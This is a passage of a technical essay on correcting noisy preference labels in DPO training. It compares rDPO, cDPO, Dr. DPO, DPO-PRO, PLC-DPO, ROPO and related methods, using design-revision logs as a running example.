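Suppose the finished dating screen is better than the draft, the model scores it higher by a margin of 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is true and 1.65 if it is false. The average, $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65$, is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a true label. The negative value doesn't affect training, which uses only the slope of the loss.

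Natarajan and colleagues allow a different flip rate for each class, provided the two rates add up to less than 1. Preference pairs need only one rate, because which screen is listed first is arbitrary. For time-order labels, this means assuming that the better of any two screens came later with probability $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the screens look like.

### cDPO and rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues applied this correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO, or rDPO. They compared it with conservative DPO, or cDPO, which they trace to a 2023 note by Mitchell. cDPO uses label smoothing, which means that it treats every label as only $1-\varepsilon$ certain:

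$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

The shorter forms follow from $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$. Both losses are the ordinary DPO loss plus a term linear in the margin $m$. This term penalises large margins in cDPO and rewards them in rDPO.

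The table shows the gradient on the margin in the dating-screen example, again with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A negative number means training raises the margin of the better screen.

| Loss | True label | False label | Average, 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.27 | +0.73 | −0.07 |
| cDPO | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.05 |
| rDPO | −0.60 | +1.06 | −0.27 |

On average, rDPO updates the model by the same amount as DPO would if every label were true. It makes a larger update than DPO for every label, including the false ones, and relies on true labels outnumbering false ones.

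With cDPO, a single label stops raising the margin when $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, which is a margin of 1.39 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. This limit helps when each pair appears only once, as in most edit logs, because ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin on every label, whether or not the label is correct. But cDPO adds to the shrinkage that random flips cause. With 20% of labels flipped and unlimited data, DPO fits a true gap of 1 as 0.57, while cDPO fits it as 0.34. The cDPO estimate is lower because smoothing has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the labels.

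rDPO would recover the full gap of 1, but at the price of variance. The difference between its response to a true label and to a false one is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as large as DPO's. That factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 12.5 at 0.46, the rate for neighbouring versions in the random-walk example. At 0.46, the straight line alone contributes a push of 5.75, when the largest push DPO ever makes is 1.

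rDPO also has no stopping point of its own. For a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs can hold it back. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if more than 80% of the labels for a pair agree, no finite margin is large enough. A pair that appears once always has 100% agreement, so a team using rDPO on an edit log would have to stop training early or use a model too simple to fit each pair separately.

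### How the corrections performed

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate classifier scored the continuations, with 1 as the most positive. After 1,000 training steps on the noisy labels, rDPO averaged 0.99, DPO 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. DPO trained on clean labels also averaged 0.99.

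Smoothing worked better for training a reward model than it did in cDPO. After reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same noisy pairs, the reviews scored 0.78 on average with no correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. So cDPO's poor result doesn't show that smoothing is useless in general.

These conditions were close to ideal, because the flips were random and the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) tested rDPO on a harder task, multilingual conversation, again with 40% of the labels flipped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred rDPO's replies to the reference replies 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% for DPO. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.9% and 60.2%. The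 differences are tiny, but rDPO should have been well ahead at this flip rate if removing the bias were all that mattered. Variance may explain why it wasn't, since the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ is 5 when $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

Results on small datasets from Natarajan and colleagues support the same conclusion. On Heart, which has 270 records, a classifier trained with the corrected loss was right 83% of the time when 20% of the labels in each class were wrong, and 57% when 40% were. On an artificial dataset whose classes a straight line can separate, accuracy was still 98.5% with 40% of the labels wrong.

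### Preparing for more than one rate

With DPO, cDPO and rDPO, as Fujisawa and colleagues prove, a false label's influence never fades to zero, however implausible the model finds it. Dr. DPO, one of the methods they compare, changes how much each pair counts and doesn't need a flip rate. It minimises

$$-\beta' \log\Big(\text{average of } \sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

over the pairs, where $\beta'$ is a constant that someone has to tune. The effect is to weight each pair in proportion to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. With $\beta' = 1$, a pair with a margin of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair with a margin of −1, and with $\beta' = 0.5$ it gets 7.4 times the weight. In the multilingual test, Dr. DPO beat DPO by about two to three percentage points with both models.

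This formula gives more weight to the pairs that the model already fits. Its name is short for "distributionally robust", which usually means preparing for the worst case, the opposite of what this weighting does. The weighting helps if the model is mostly right, but if the model has wrongly learned to prefer crowded screens, the formula would give less weight to the labels that could correct it.

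DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, does prepare for the worst, within limits. It starts from a soft label $q$, an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first item. Training then replaces $q$ with whichever end of the range

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

most contradicts the model's current ordering, cut off at 0 and 1. The constant $\rho$ sets the width of the range. Suppose $q = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.1$. If the model already favours the first item, it trains as if only 56% of people agreed, and if it favours the second, as if 84% preferred the first. When opinion is more evenly divided than about 65 to 35, the safest answer is a tie, so the model learns no preference at all.

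If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, as it is for every time-order label, the range has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels to $1-\varepsilon$ first, but then the method requires a flip rate after all.

They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies. A reward model supplied the true preferences, which they mixed with the reverse preferences at a rate of 0.3 or 0.6. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of replies that beat the dataset's preferred reply, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini.

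| Method | No noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level by the reward model's measure, but in their figures both Dr. DPO and plain DPO did better at 0.3. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO also did worse than both when there was no noise. It came first on both measures only at 0.6, where most of the training preferences are wrong. A cautious method has an advantage there because it learns less from them.

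DPO-PRO did better in a second experiment, in which a model wrote rules for allocating a limited number of health-service phone calls. With noise of 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 45.0% for DPO. But without noise, it won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Wrong labels shouldn't nearly double a method's score, so these percentages are probably very uncertain.

DPO-PRO is not an obvious improvement on DPO for revision histories. It would be most useful when a team has real soft labels, for instance because several designers have judged the same pairs.

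### Finding the flip rate of a revision history

Every method in this family except Dr. DPO needs some estimate of how often the labels are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* and Chowdhury and colleagues both trained with several rates and kept the one whose model best predicted held-out labels. The held-out labels can be noisy too. If 20% of them are flipped at random, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 74% of them and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 68%, so the better model still scores higher.

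This method would fail if the held-out labels were inferred from the order of the revisions, because they would contain the same systematic errors as the training labels. At least the held-out pairs need new human judgements.

Fresh judgements also give the rate directly. Suppose designers re-judge 200 pairs and agree with time order on 70% of them. If the designers are always right, the flip rate is 0.30. If they make mistakes 10% of the time, some of the disagreements are their own errors, and the estimate falls to

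$$\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\delta) - a}{1-2\delta} = \frac{0.9 - 0.7}{0.8} = 0.25$$

where $a$ is the agreement and $\delta$ the judges' error rate. Having two designers judge the same pairs gives a way to estimate $\delta$. If they err independently 10% of the time, they should agree on 82% of pairs.

With a sample of 200, the plausible range around an estimated rate of 0.30 is about 0.24 to 0.36, even if the judges are perfect. Across that range, the constant push in rDPO rises from 0.46 to 1.29. Underestimating the rate is safer than overestimating it. If the true rate is 0.2 and the learner assumes 0.1, it estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.72, which is still closer than with no correction. If it assumes 0.3, it estimates the same gap as 1.7, and any true gap above 1.6 becomes infinite. The order of the scores is right in both cases, which may explain why Natarajan and colleagues found that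 misstating the rate usually did little harm to a classifier.

Reverts give only a weak lower bound on the rate of wrong labels. If designers backtrack as often as programmers, returns to an earlier screen account for about 0.2% of the labels in an average RARE session. Counting 25 false labels for each abandoned idea raises that to 4%. The random walk has no deliberate reverts, yet its flip rate between neighbours is 46%.

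The number of steps between versions is more informative. A team could re-judge pairs at several distances and fit a smooth curve, which would give a high rate of wrong labels to a pair 10 steps apart and a low rate to a pair 400 steps apart. The same curve could supply DPO-PRO with soft labels. The Kialo claims would need almost no correction.

Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate the rate, but without fresh judgements. They train a model with a loss that largely ignores labels to which the model gives low probability, then calculate the share of the data that the loss ignored. In the film-review task, the estimate was accurate up to a true rate of about 0.2 and then stopped rising. At a true rate of 0.4, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 depending on a setting that has to be chosen in advance. The method assumes that a well-trained model gives false labels low probability, which is reasonable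 when one option is clearly better but not when two screens differ by one box.

On a public set of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic, this method estimated a flip rate of about 0.25. Chowdhury and colleagues had found that rDPO predicted held-out labels from the same source best with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. *ROPO (2024)* cites earlier findings that 20% to 40% of labels in preference data generally are wrong or ambiguous. The best $\varepsilon$ for training may well be lower than the true flip rate, because a lower setting also reduces the variance.

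Ordinary DPO is enough for some datasets, where preferred and rejected examples lie far enough apart in the model's internal representation. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation first. It depends on the model as well as the data. On one set of statements, it was 3.3 for a small Llama model and 7.2 for a larger one trained to follow instructions.

### When the errors come in stretches

A single rate poorly describes a session in which exploration produces most of the false labels. In the random walk with an early dip, the flip rate for versions 100 steps apart is 0.84 in the first quarter and 0.16 afterwards. If 25% of the pairs come from the first quarter, the average rate is 0.33.

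The table shows what happens to a true gap of 1, given unlimited data.

| Loss | Early pairs | Later pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.65 | 0.65 |
| rDPO, one rate of 0.33 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| rDPO, a rate for each stage | 1 | 1 |

When rDPO uses a single error rate for all pairs, its correction amplifies wrong preferences as much as right ones. If the early pairs mostly train the learner to prefer spare buttons, rDPO strengthens that preference. The same problem occurred in the simulations by Luo and colleagues.

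Giving each stage its own rate solves the problem in this example. For early pairs, $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative, which reverses the label, so the learner trains on "earlier is better" and assumes that 16% of the reversed labels are wrong. Reversing labels is risky with real designers because if someone starts by straightening margins, the learner would count those good edits as damage just because most other people start by experimenting. Leaving out the early pairs would be safer unless re-judged pairs clearly show an error rate well above one half.

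When the flip rate varies between pairs, rDPO also reacts most strongly to the pairs with the least reliable labels. Multiplying each pair's loss by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ roughly cancels the extra variance. A label with a flip rate of 0.16 then counts about 72 times as much as one with a rate of 0.46.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, a small model learns during training to predict a rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair from its features, and the generator minimises

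$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Here the correction applies to the predicted probability instead of the loss. If the assumed error rates are correct, this also recovers the true preferences with unlimited data, and implausible labels affect training much less. With an error rate of 0.2, a label that contradicts a margin of 5 produces a gradient of size 0.02 with respect to the margin, compared with 0.99 in DPO and 1.33 in rDPO.

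The paper tested this by flipping labels according to features of the replies, so the errors fell on particular kinds of pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, a small model trained with rDPO ordered 57% of test pairs correctly on one dataset and 48% on another, slightly worse than DPO on both. The method with learned rates scored 99% and 71%. That method had an advantage because its model for predicting the flips had the same mathematical form as the one that produced them.

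For a design log, the features could include the stage of the session, the gap between the versions and whether the designer later undid the change. But the labels alone aren't always enough to tell errors from preferences. If nearly every designer adds clutter early, "designers like clutter" and "early labels are usually wrong" explain the time-order labels equally well. The convergence proof in *When Human Preferences Flip* avoids this problem by assuming that the preference model is already accurate.

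Re-judging pairs can answer the question. Collecting 200 judgements for each quarter of the session would take a little under three hours at the pace of the ranking task in the study by Wu and colleagues. Dividing the same 800 judgements among four quarters and four gaps would leave only 50 for each combination, enough to estimate each rate to within about 14 percentage points.

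## Finding the individual labels that are wrong

A flip rate measures how many labels are false, but not which ones. To find the false ones, several recent methods use the model that is being trained. Suppose 500 comparisons favour aligned boxes and 20 favour crooked ones. After a little training, the model will prefer aligned boxes, and those 20 labels will have the highest losses.

This works because models usually fit shared patterns before exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) describes experiments with real and random labels in which networks learned simple patterns first and memorised the noise later. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found the same order even in a linear model, where correct labels dominate the early updates and wrong labels dominate the later ones. By the end of training, the model has fitted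 every false label, so the false labels no longer stand out. *ChronoSelect* (2025) uses the term "small-loss hypothesis" for the working assumption that examples whose loss stays small are probably labelled correctly.

The detector is therefore useful only for part of the training, and how useful depends on the data. *ROPO* has a condition for DPO. Take one pair with a true label and one with a false label, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of people who prefer the better item in each. The true label is certain to have the lower loss only if the model's predicted probabilities are within

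$$\delta < \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2}\,(p_1 + p_2 - 1)$$

of the best fit to the noisy data. With a flip rate of 0.3 and 60% agreement on both pairs, the model has to be within 4 percentage points, which is a lot to ask halfway through training. For versions 100 steps apart in the random-walk example, with a flip rate of 0.16, the limit is 31 points if 95% of people agree on each pair. For neighbouring versions it is under 4 points, even with that much agreement.

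### Drop, down-weight or reverse

A learner can drop a pair with a suspect label, give it less weight, or reverse the label. Reversing keeps the most information, but it makes the label false if the original was correct. If a share $c$ of the suspect labels really are false, the random-flip formula implies that a reversed label is worth $(2c-1)^2$ of a correct one. That is 64% when $c = 0.9$ but only 4% when $c = 0.6$, where dropping the pair would lose almost nothing. Giving the pair less weight is the cautious choice, although a false label still trains the model toward the wrong preference.

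### How PLC-DPO sorts the pairs

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, combine all of these responses and add a third kind of pair, the tie. Their method starts from the DPO margin $m$, which is positive when the model agrees with the label. It compares $m$ with a running average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of recent margins:

$$z = \frac{m - \mu}{s}$$

Three weights then measure how far the pair looks clean, flipped or tied:

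$$w_{\text{clean}} \propto e^{z/\tau_d}, \qquad w_{\text{flip}} \propto e^{-z/\tau_d}, \qquad w_{\text{tie}} \propto e^{-|z|/\tau_t}$$

The constants $\tau_d$ and $\tau_t$ set how sharply the weights respond to $z$. Each weight also has a starting value, left out here, and the three add up to 1. Each one multiplies its own loss. With $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ as before,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}} = w_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m) + w_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m) + w_{\text{tie}}\max\big(\ell(m), \ell(-m)\big)$$

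The clean loss is ordinary DPO, and the flipped loss is DPO with the label reversed. The tied loss is the larger of the two, so it is smallest when the margin is zero. Training treats the weights on these three losses as fixed during each update, so the model can't lower its loss by reclassifying the pair.

Early margins are mostly noise, so the method runs plain DPO for the first 7% of training in its default setting. After that it mixes the two losses:

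$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma C)\,\ell(m) + \gamma C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}$$

Here $\gamma$ rises to 0.85. The confidence gate $C$ is 0 when the three weights are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dominates.

The table shows the effect at full strength, assuming that the starting values are equal and that recent margins have a mean and standard deviation of 1. A negative push raises the margin.

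| Margin | $z$ | Clean, flipped and tied weights | Push from DPO | Push from PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.91, 0.02, 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.02, 0.91, 0.06 | −0.50 | +0.22 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.00, 0.99, 0.00 | −0.73 | +0.11 |

The method reverses the label of the pair with a margin of 0, even though the model favours neither version, because it reverses any label whose margin is below average. Starting values that favour clean labels would lower the threshold but not remove the problem. This problem matters for edit logs, where two neighbouring screens will usually have a smaller margin than a draft and a finished screen. If a team trained on both kinds of pair together, PLC-DPO would tend to reverse the neighbours' labels whether or not they were correct. Keeping a separate average for each distance between versions should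 help.

### How well it worked

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other methods for noisy labels on 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark. On average, replies from models trained with PLC-DPO beat those of a DPO model trained on the same data 60.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the next best method, which they call rDPO. This may not be the rDPO that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on reply length for it when describing their experiments.

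The scores behind the average vary widely between datasets. On UltraFeedback, a large set of chatbot comparisons, PLC-DPO scored 60.7% and ROPO 59.6%. On a dataset with improved preferred replies, rDPO scored higher than PLC-DPO, 78.9% to 74.3%. On two fairly clean datasets, PLC-DPO scored 50.6% and 50.2%, so it made almost no difference there.

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew when the researchers flipped labels at random. With 30% of labels flipped in the two clean datasets, PLC-DPO won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same labels. ROPO was close behind, with 69.3% and 68.7%. In a separate test on 80 prompts against DPO trained on the original labels, PLC-DPO won 61.9% and ROPO 56.9%. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

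Winning more comparisons doesn't show that the method found the labels that are wrong. In one run with 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair got a higher flip weight than an untouched one 73% of the time. But in a test that flipped labels on hard pairs, the figure was 29%, worse than guessing, when 5% of labels were flipped, and only 59% when 30% were flipped. Cho and colleagues note that the untouched pairs also contain natural errors, and they describe the weights as signals for training, not as an audit of the data. A team that uses the weights to clean an edit log should therefore keep the originals.

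### Edits that change nothing important

Many steps in a design log make the design neither better nor worse. For example, a designer might nudge a photo by one grid square or swap one icon for an equally good one. The "later is better" rule still labels the later version as preferred, and reversing that label would be just as arbitrary. The tied loss is correct for these steps because it pushes the margin between the two versions towards zero.

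Cho and colleagues tested this by replacing 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose replies had equal scores. PLC-DPO then beat DPO 68.5% of the time, up from 58.3% without the added ties. They also scored 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 when the judges were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided, and 0.100 when most of them called it a tie.

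The weights are in the right order but barely differ. With equal starting values, the tie weight can never exceed one third, because either the clean or the flipped weight is always at least as large. In one set of benchmarks, removing the tied state lowered the method's average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%. For interface design, the log offers better evidence of a tie. A rule could mark any edit that moves one box by a single square as a probable tie, unless the move fixes an alignment.

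### Four other detectors

*ROPO* removes pairs whose labels are likely to be wrong. It first changes the loss so that labels that strongly contradict the model's preference count for less. With the recommended setting, a label that contradicts a margin of 5 gets a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.99 in DPO, and pairs on which the model is undecided get the most weight. The method also periodically discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In a test on summaries, 60% of the discarded pairs had flipped labels, compared with 34% when DPO's loss was used to choose them. Because the other 40% of the pairs ROPO discarded had correct labels, dropping the pairs is a better choice than reversing their labels.

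On one dataset with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding this filtering raised it to 88.1%. The larger gain from the loss suggests that filtering is not the most effective part of the method, although the paper says it is.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct. For DPO their formula reduces to

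$$w = \sigma\!\left(m + \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the person who gave the label. The method estimates that rate during training, as one minus the average of $w$ over the person's labels. The loss gives weight $w$ to the recorded direction and $1-w$ to the opposite one. Cao and colleagues write that a small $w$ flips the direction of training, but for DPO it only weakens the push. The gradient on the margin is $\sigma(m) - w$, which stays negative as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of −3, $w$ is 0.31 and the push is −0.26, compared with −0.95 in DPO. This is the same gradient as in *When Human Preferences Flip*, with one rate per person instead of one per pair.

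With Mistral-7B, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on a standard chatbot benchmark from 28.5% to 35.5%. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce such a benefit. In their 57 comparisons, RE-PO averaged 49.2%, slightly worse than plain DPO. A rate for each designer would reveal a careless designer, but not a habit that all the designers shared.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens. At each position, the method ranks the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected token among all the tokens in the batch. It gives the position less weight if the rejected token ranks much higher than the preferred one. The published settings keep every weight between about 1.1 and 2.0, so no token is ignored. With 40% of the labels flipped in a harmlessness dataset, 53% of the trained model's replies were safe, compared with 48% for Dr. DPO, the best competing method, and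 38% for DPO.

PORT compares tokens by position to set their weights. This seems well suited to two versions of a screen's code that differ in one coordinate, but if the designer inserts a button near the top, everything after it shifts, and the method compares unrelated tokens for the rest of the file.

Zhu and colleagues also show that, if flips are random, down-weighting is sure to help only when the flip rate exceeds the average of $\sigma(-m)$. That average is one half at the start of training, so early down-weighting removes more good evidence than bad. With a flip rate of 0.2, the margins have to reach about 1.4 before down-weighting is sure to help. This is a good argument for a warm-up like the one in PLC-DPO.

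*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses two thresholds on the reward model's loss to find wrong labels for robots and other systems that learn by reinforcement. It keeps labels below the lower threshold, reverses those above the upper one, and leaves out those in between. The lower threshold comes from a bound on the loss of false labels. If every true label has a loss of at most 0.2, the model gives the right direction a probability of at least 0.82, so a false label has a probability of at most 0.18 and a loss of at least 1.71. When two screens are nearly equal, though, true and false labels both have a loss close to 0.69, and no threshold can separate them.

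Early mistakes in selecting labels tend to compound, so Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict how unfamiliar a situation is, which gives it a better starting point than random values. In two simulated walking tasks with 30% of labels flipped, robots trained this way lost less performance when preference learning began and recovered sooner. Across six tasks, their method, RIME, did better than earlier methods when labels were noisy.

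### Where the figure of 20% to 40% comes from

Papers on these methods often justify them by stating that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. ROPO and RE-PO both cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) for that figure, which Gao and colleagues compiled from other studies. Their only entry for human labels is 19% to 37%, which they attribute to crowd workers.

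That entry comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which measured how often two people agreed on which of two chatbot answers was better. They agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when ties counted as a third option, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The judges were mostly graduate students, whom the paper describes as more skilled than the average crowd worker.

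The rate at which two people disagree doesn't measure how often either is wrong. Two people will agree about 81% of the time if each independently makes mistakes 11% of the time, or if nobody makes mistakes and 89% of people prefer one answer. The 63% is even harder to interpret, because with three possible answers, two people guessing at random would agree only a third of the time.

The other entries in the compilation measure how often AI judges and reward models disagree with people, and they range from 15% to 42%. These rates describe the AI systems and are only weak evidence of how many human labels are false. None of the figures covers labels inferred from time order, where the share of false labels could be 2% or 46% depending on the distance between versions.

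Another often-repeated claim from the same paper is that 10 more percentage points of label noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Gao and colleagues saw losses of 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% of labels were already wrong. When fewer than 30% were wrong, the same increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Step-level labels may well be noisy enough to cause the larger losses.

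### When false labels agree with one another

All five detectors look for labels that conflict with the common pattern, so they fail if that pattern is wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label two well-known sets of small images and compared the results with the correct labels. Workers made systematic mistakes, such as confusing trucks with cars much more often than with animals. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A model that learned the most common label for shrews would flag the correct labels as suspicious.

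The random walk with an early dip has the same problem, since at a distance of 100 steps 84% of the early labels are false but only 16% of the later ones. Suppose a partly trained model can recognise early screens and has learned the majority label for each stage. If it reverses every label that differs from its prediction, all the later labels become correct and all the early ones become false. With a quarter of the pairs coming from the early stage, the overall error rate falls from 33% to 25%. But the few early labels that were correct are now false too, so further training on these labels can only reinforce the model's mistake.

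This is self-confirmation, and the methods' designers know about it. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO against an independent reward model on 8,000 pairs. The reward model disagreed with 23% of the dataset's labels. When a pair it disagreed on was compared with a pair it agreed on, the first had the higher flip weight 78% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the weights identified flipped labels.

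These results are reassuring about random errors, but less so about a habit many designers share. A longer warm-up would only give the model more time to learn that habit, and a second model trained on similar logs would probably make the same mistake. An outside check has to come from people who judge the screens afresh, or from something in the log that doesn't depend on the model.

### Using exact returns to correct labels

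The most useful such evidence is an exact return to an earlier version. When a designer spends 40 steps on a map and then restores the old screen, the log marks where the detour began and ended, whatever any model thinks of maps. Turning that into labels takes a few steps:

1. Reduce each version to a sorted list of its boxes, with their classes and coordinates, so that identical screens match even if the program has renumbered their elements.
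2. Find each version $S_j$ that matches an earlier version $S_i$ with something different in between.
3. Remove the time-order labels inside the loop, and treat $S_i$ and $S_j$ as one screen.
4. Add one new pair, $S_j \succ S_{j-1}$, since the designer had the last version of the map on screen and chose the old one over it. If $S_{j-1}$ turns up again later, leave the pair out, because the designer may only have been switching back and forth to compare.

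For the map, the rule replaces 41 labels that cancel out with one pair that reflects a decision. Reversing all 40 labels would instead mark every version as worse than the one before, though some of those steps probably improved the map.

Comparing whole screens misses partial returns. If the designer moves a photo, works on the heading, and then puts the photo back, the whole screen never repeats. Tracking each box separately, as Yoon and Myers did with pieces of code, would find the reversal. A learner could then label the current screen as preferred over a copy that has the photo in the rejected place. The designer never saw that copy, so the label is a little less certain, but it isolates the choice of where to put the photo.

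Returns are too rare to clean a whole log, and they don't reveal half-finished swaps or spare elements that the designer removes one by one. But at the rate Yoon and Myers measured for programmers, the 836 RARE sessions would contain roughly 1,200 returns, which is enough to test a detector. Each return supplies a pair, the old screen and the last version of the detour, for which "later is better" is very probably false. If PLC-DPO gives the labels on these pairs no higher a flip weight than the labels on other pairs the same distance apart, it isn't finding the errors that matter in design work.

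No study seems to have run such a test. The published experiments on PLC-DPO, ROPO, RE-PO, PORT and RIME use chatbot replies, summaries or simulated robots, and the researchers introduced nearly all of the known errors themselves, either at random or according to a score. MultiPref comes closest to natural noise because it contains real disagreements between people, but its judges were comparing finished replies, not revising them.
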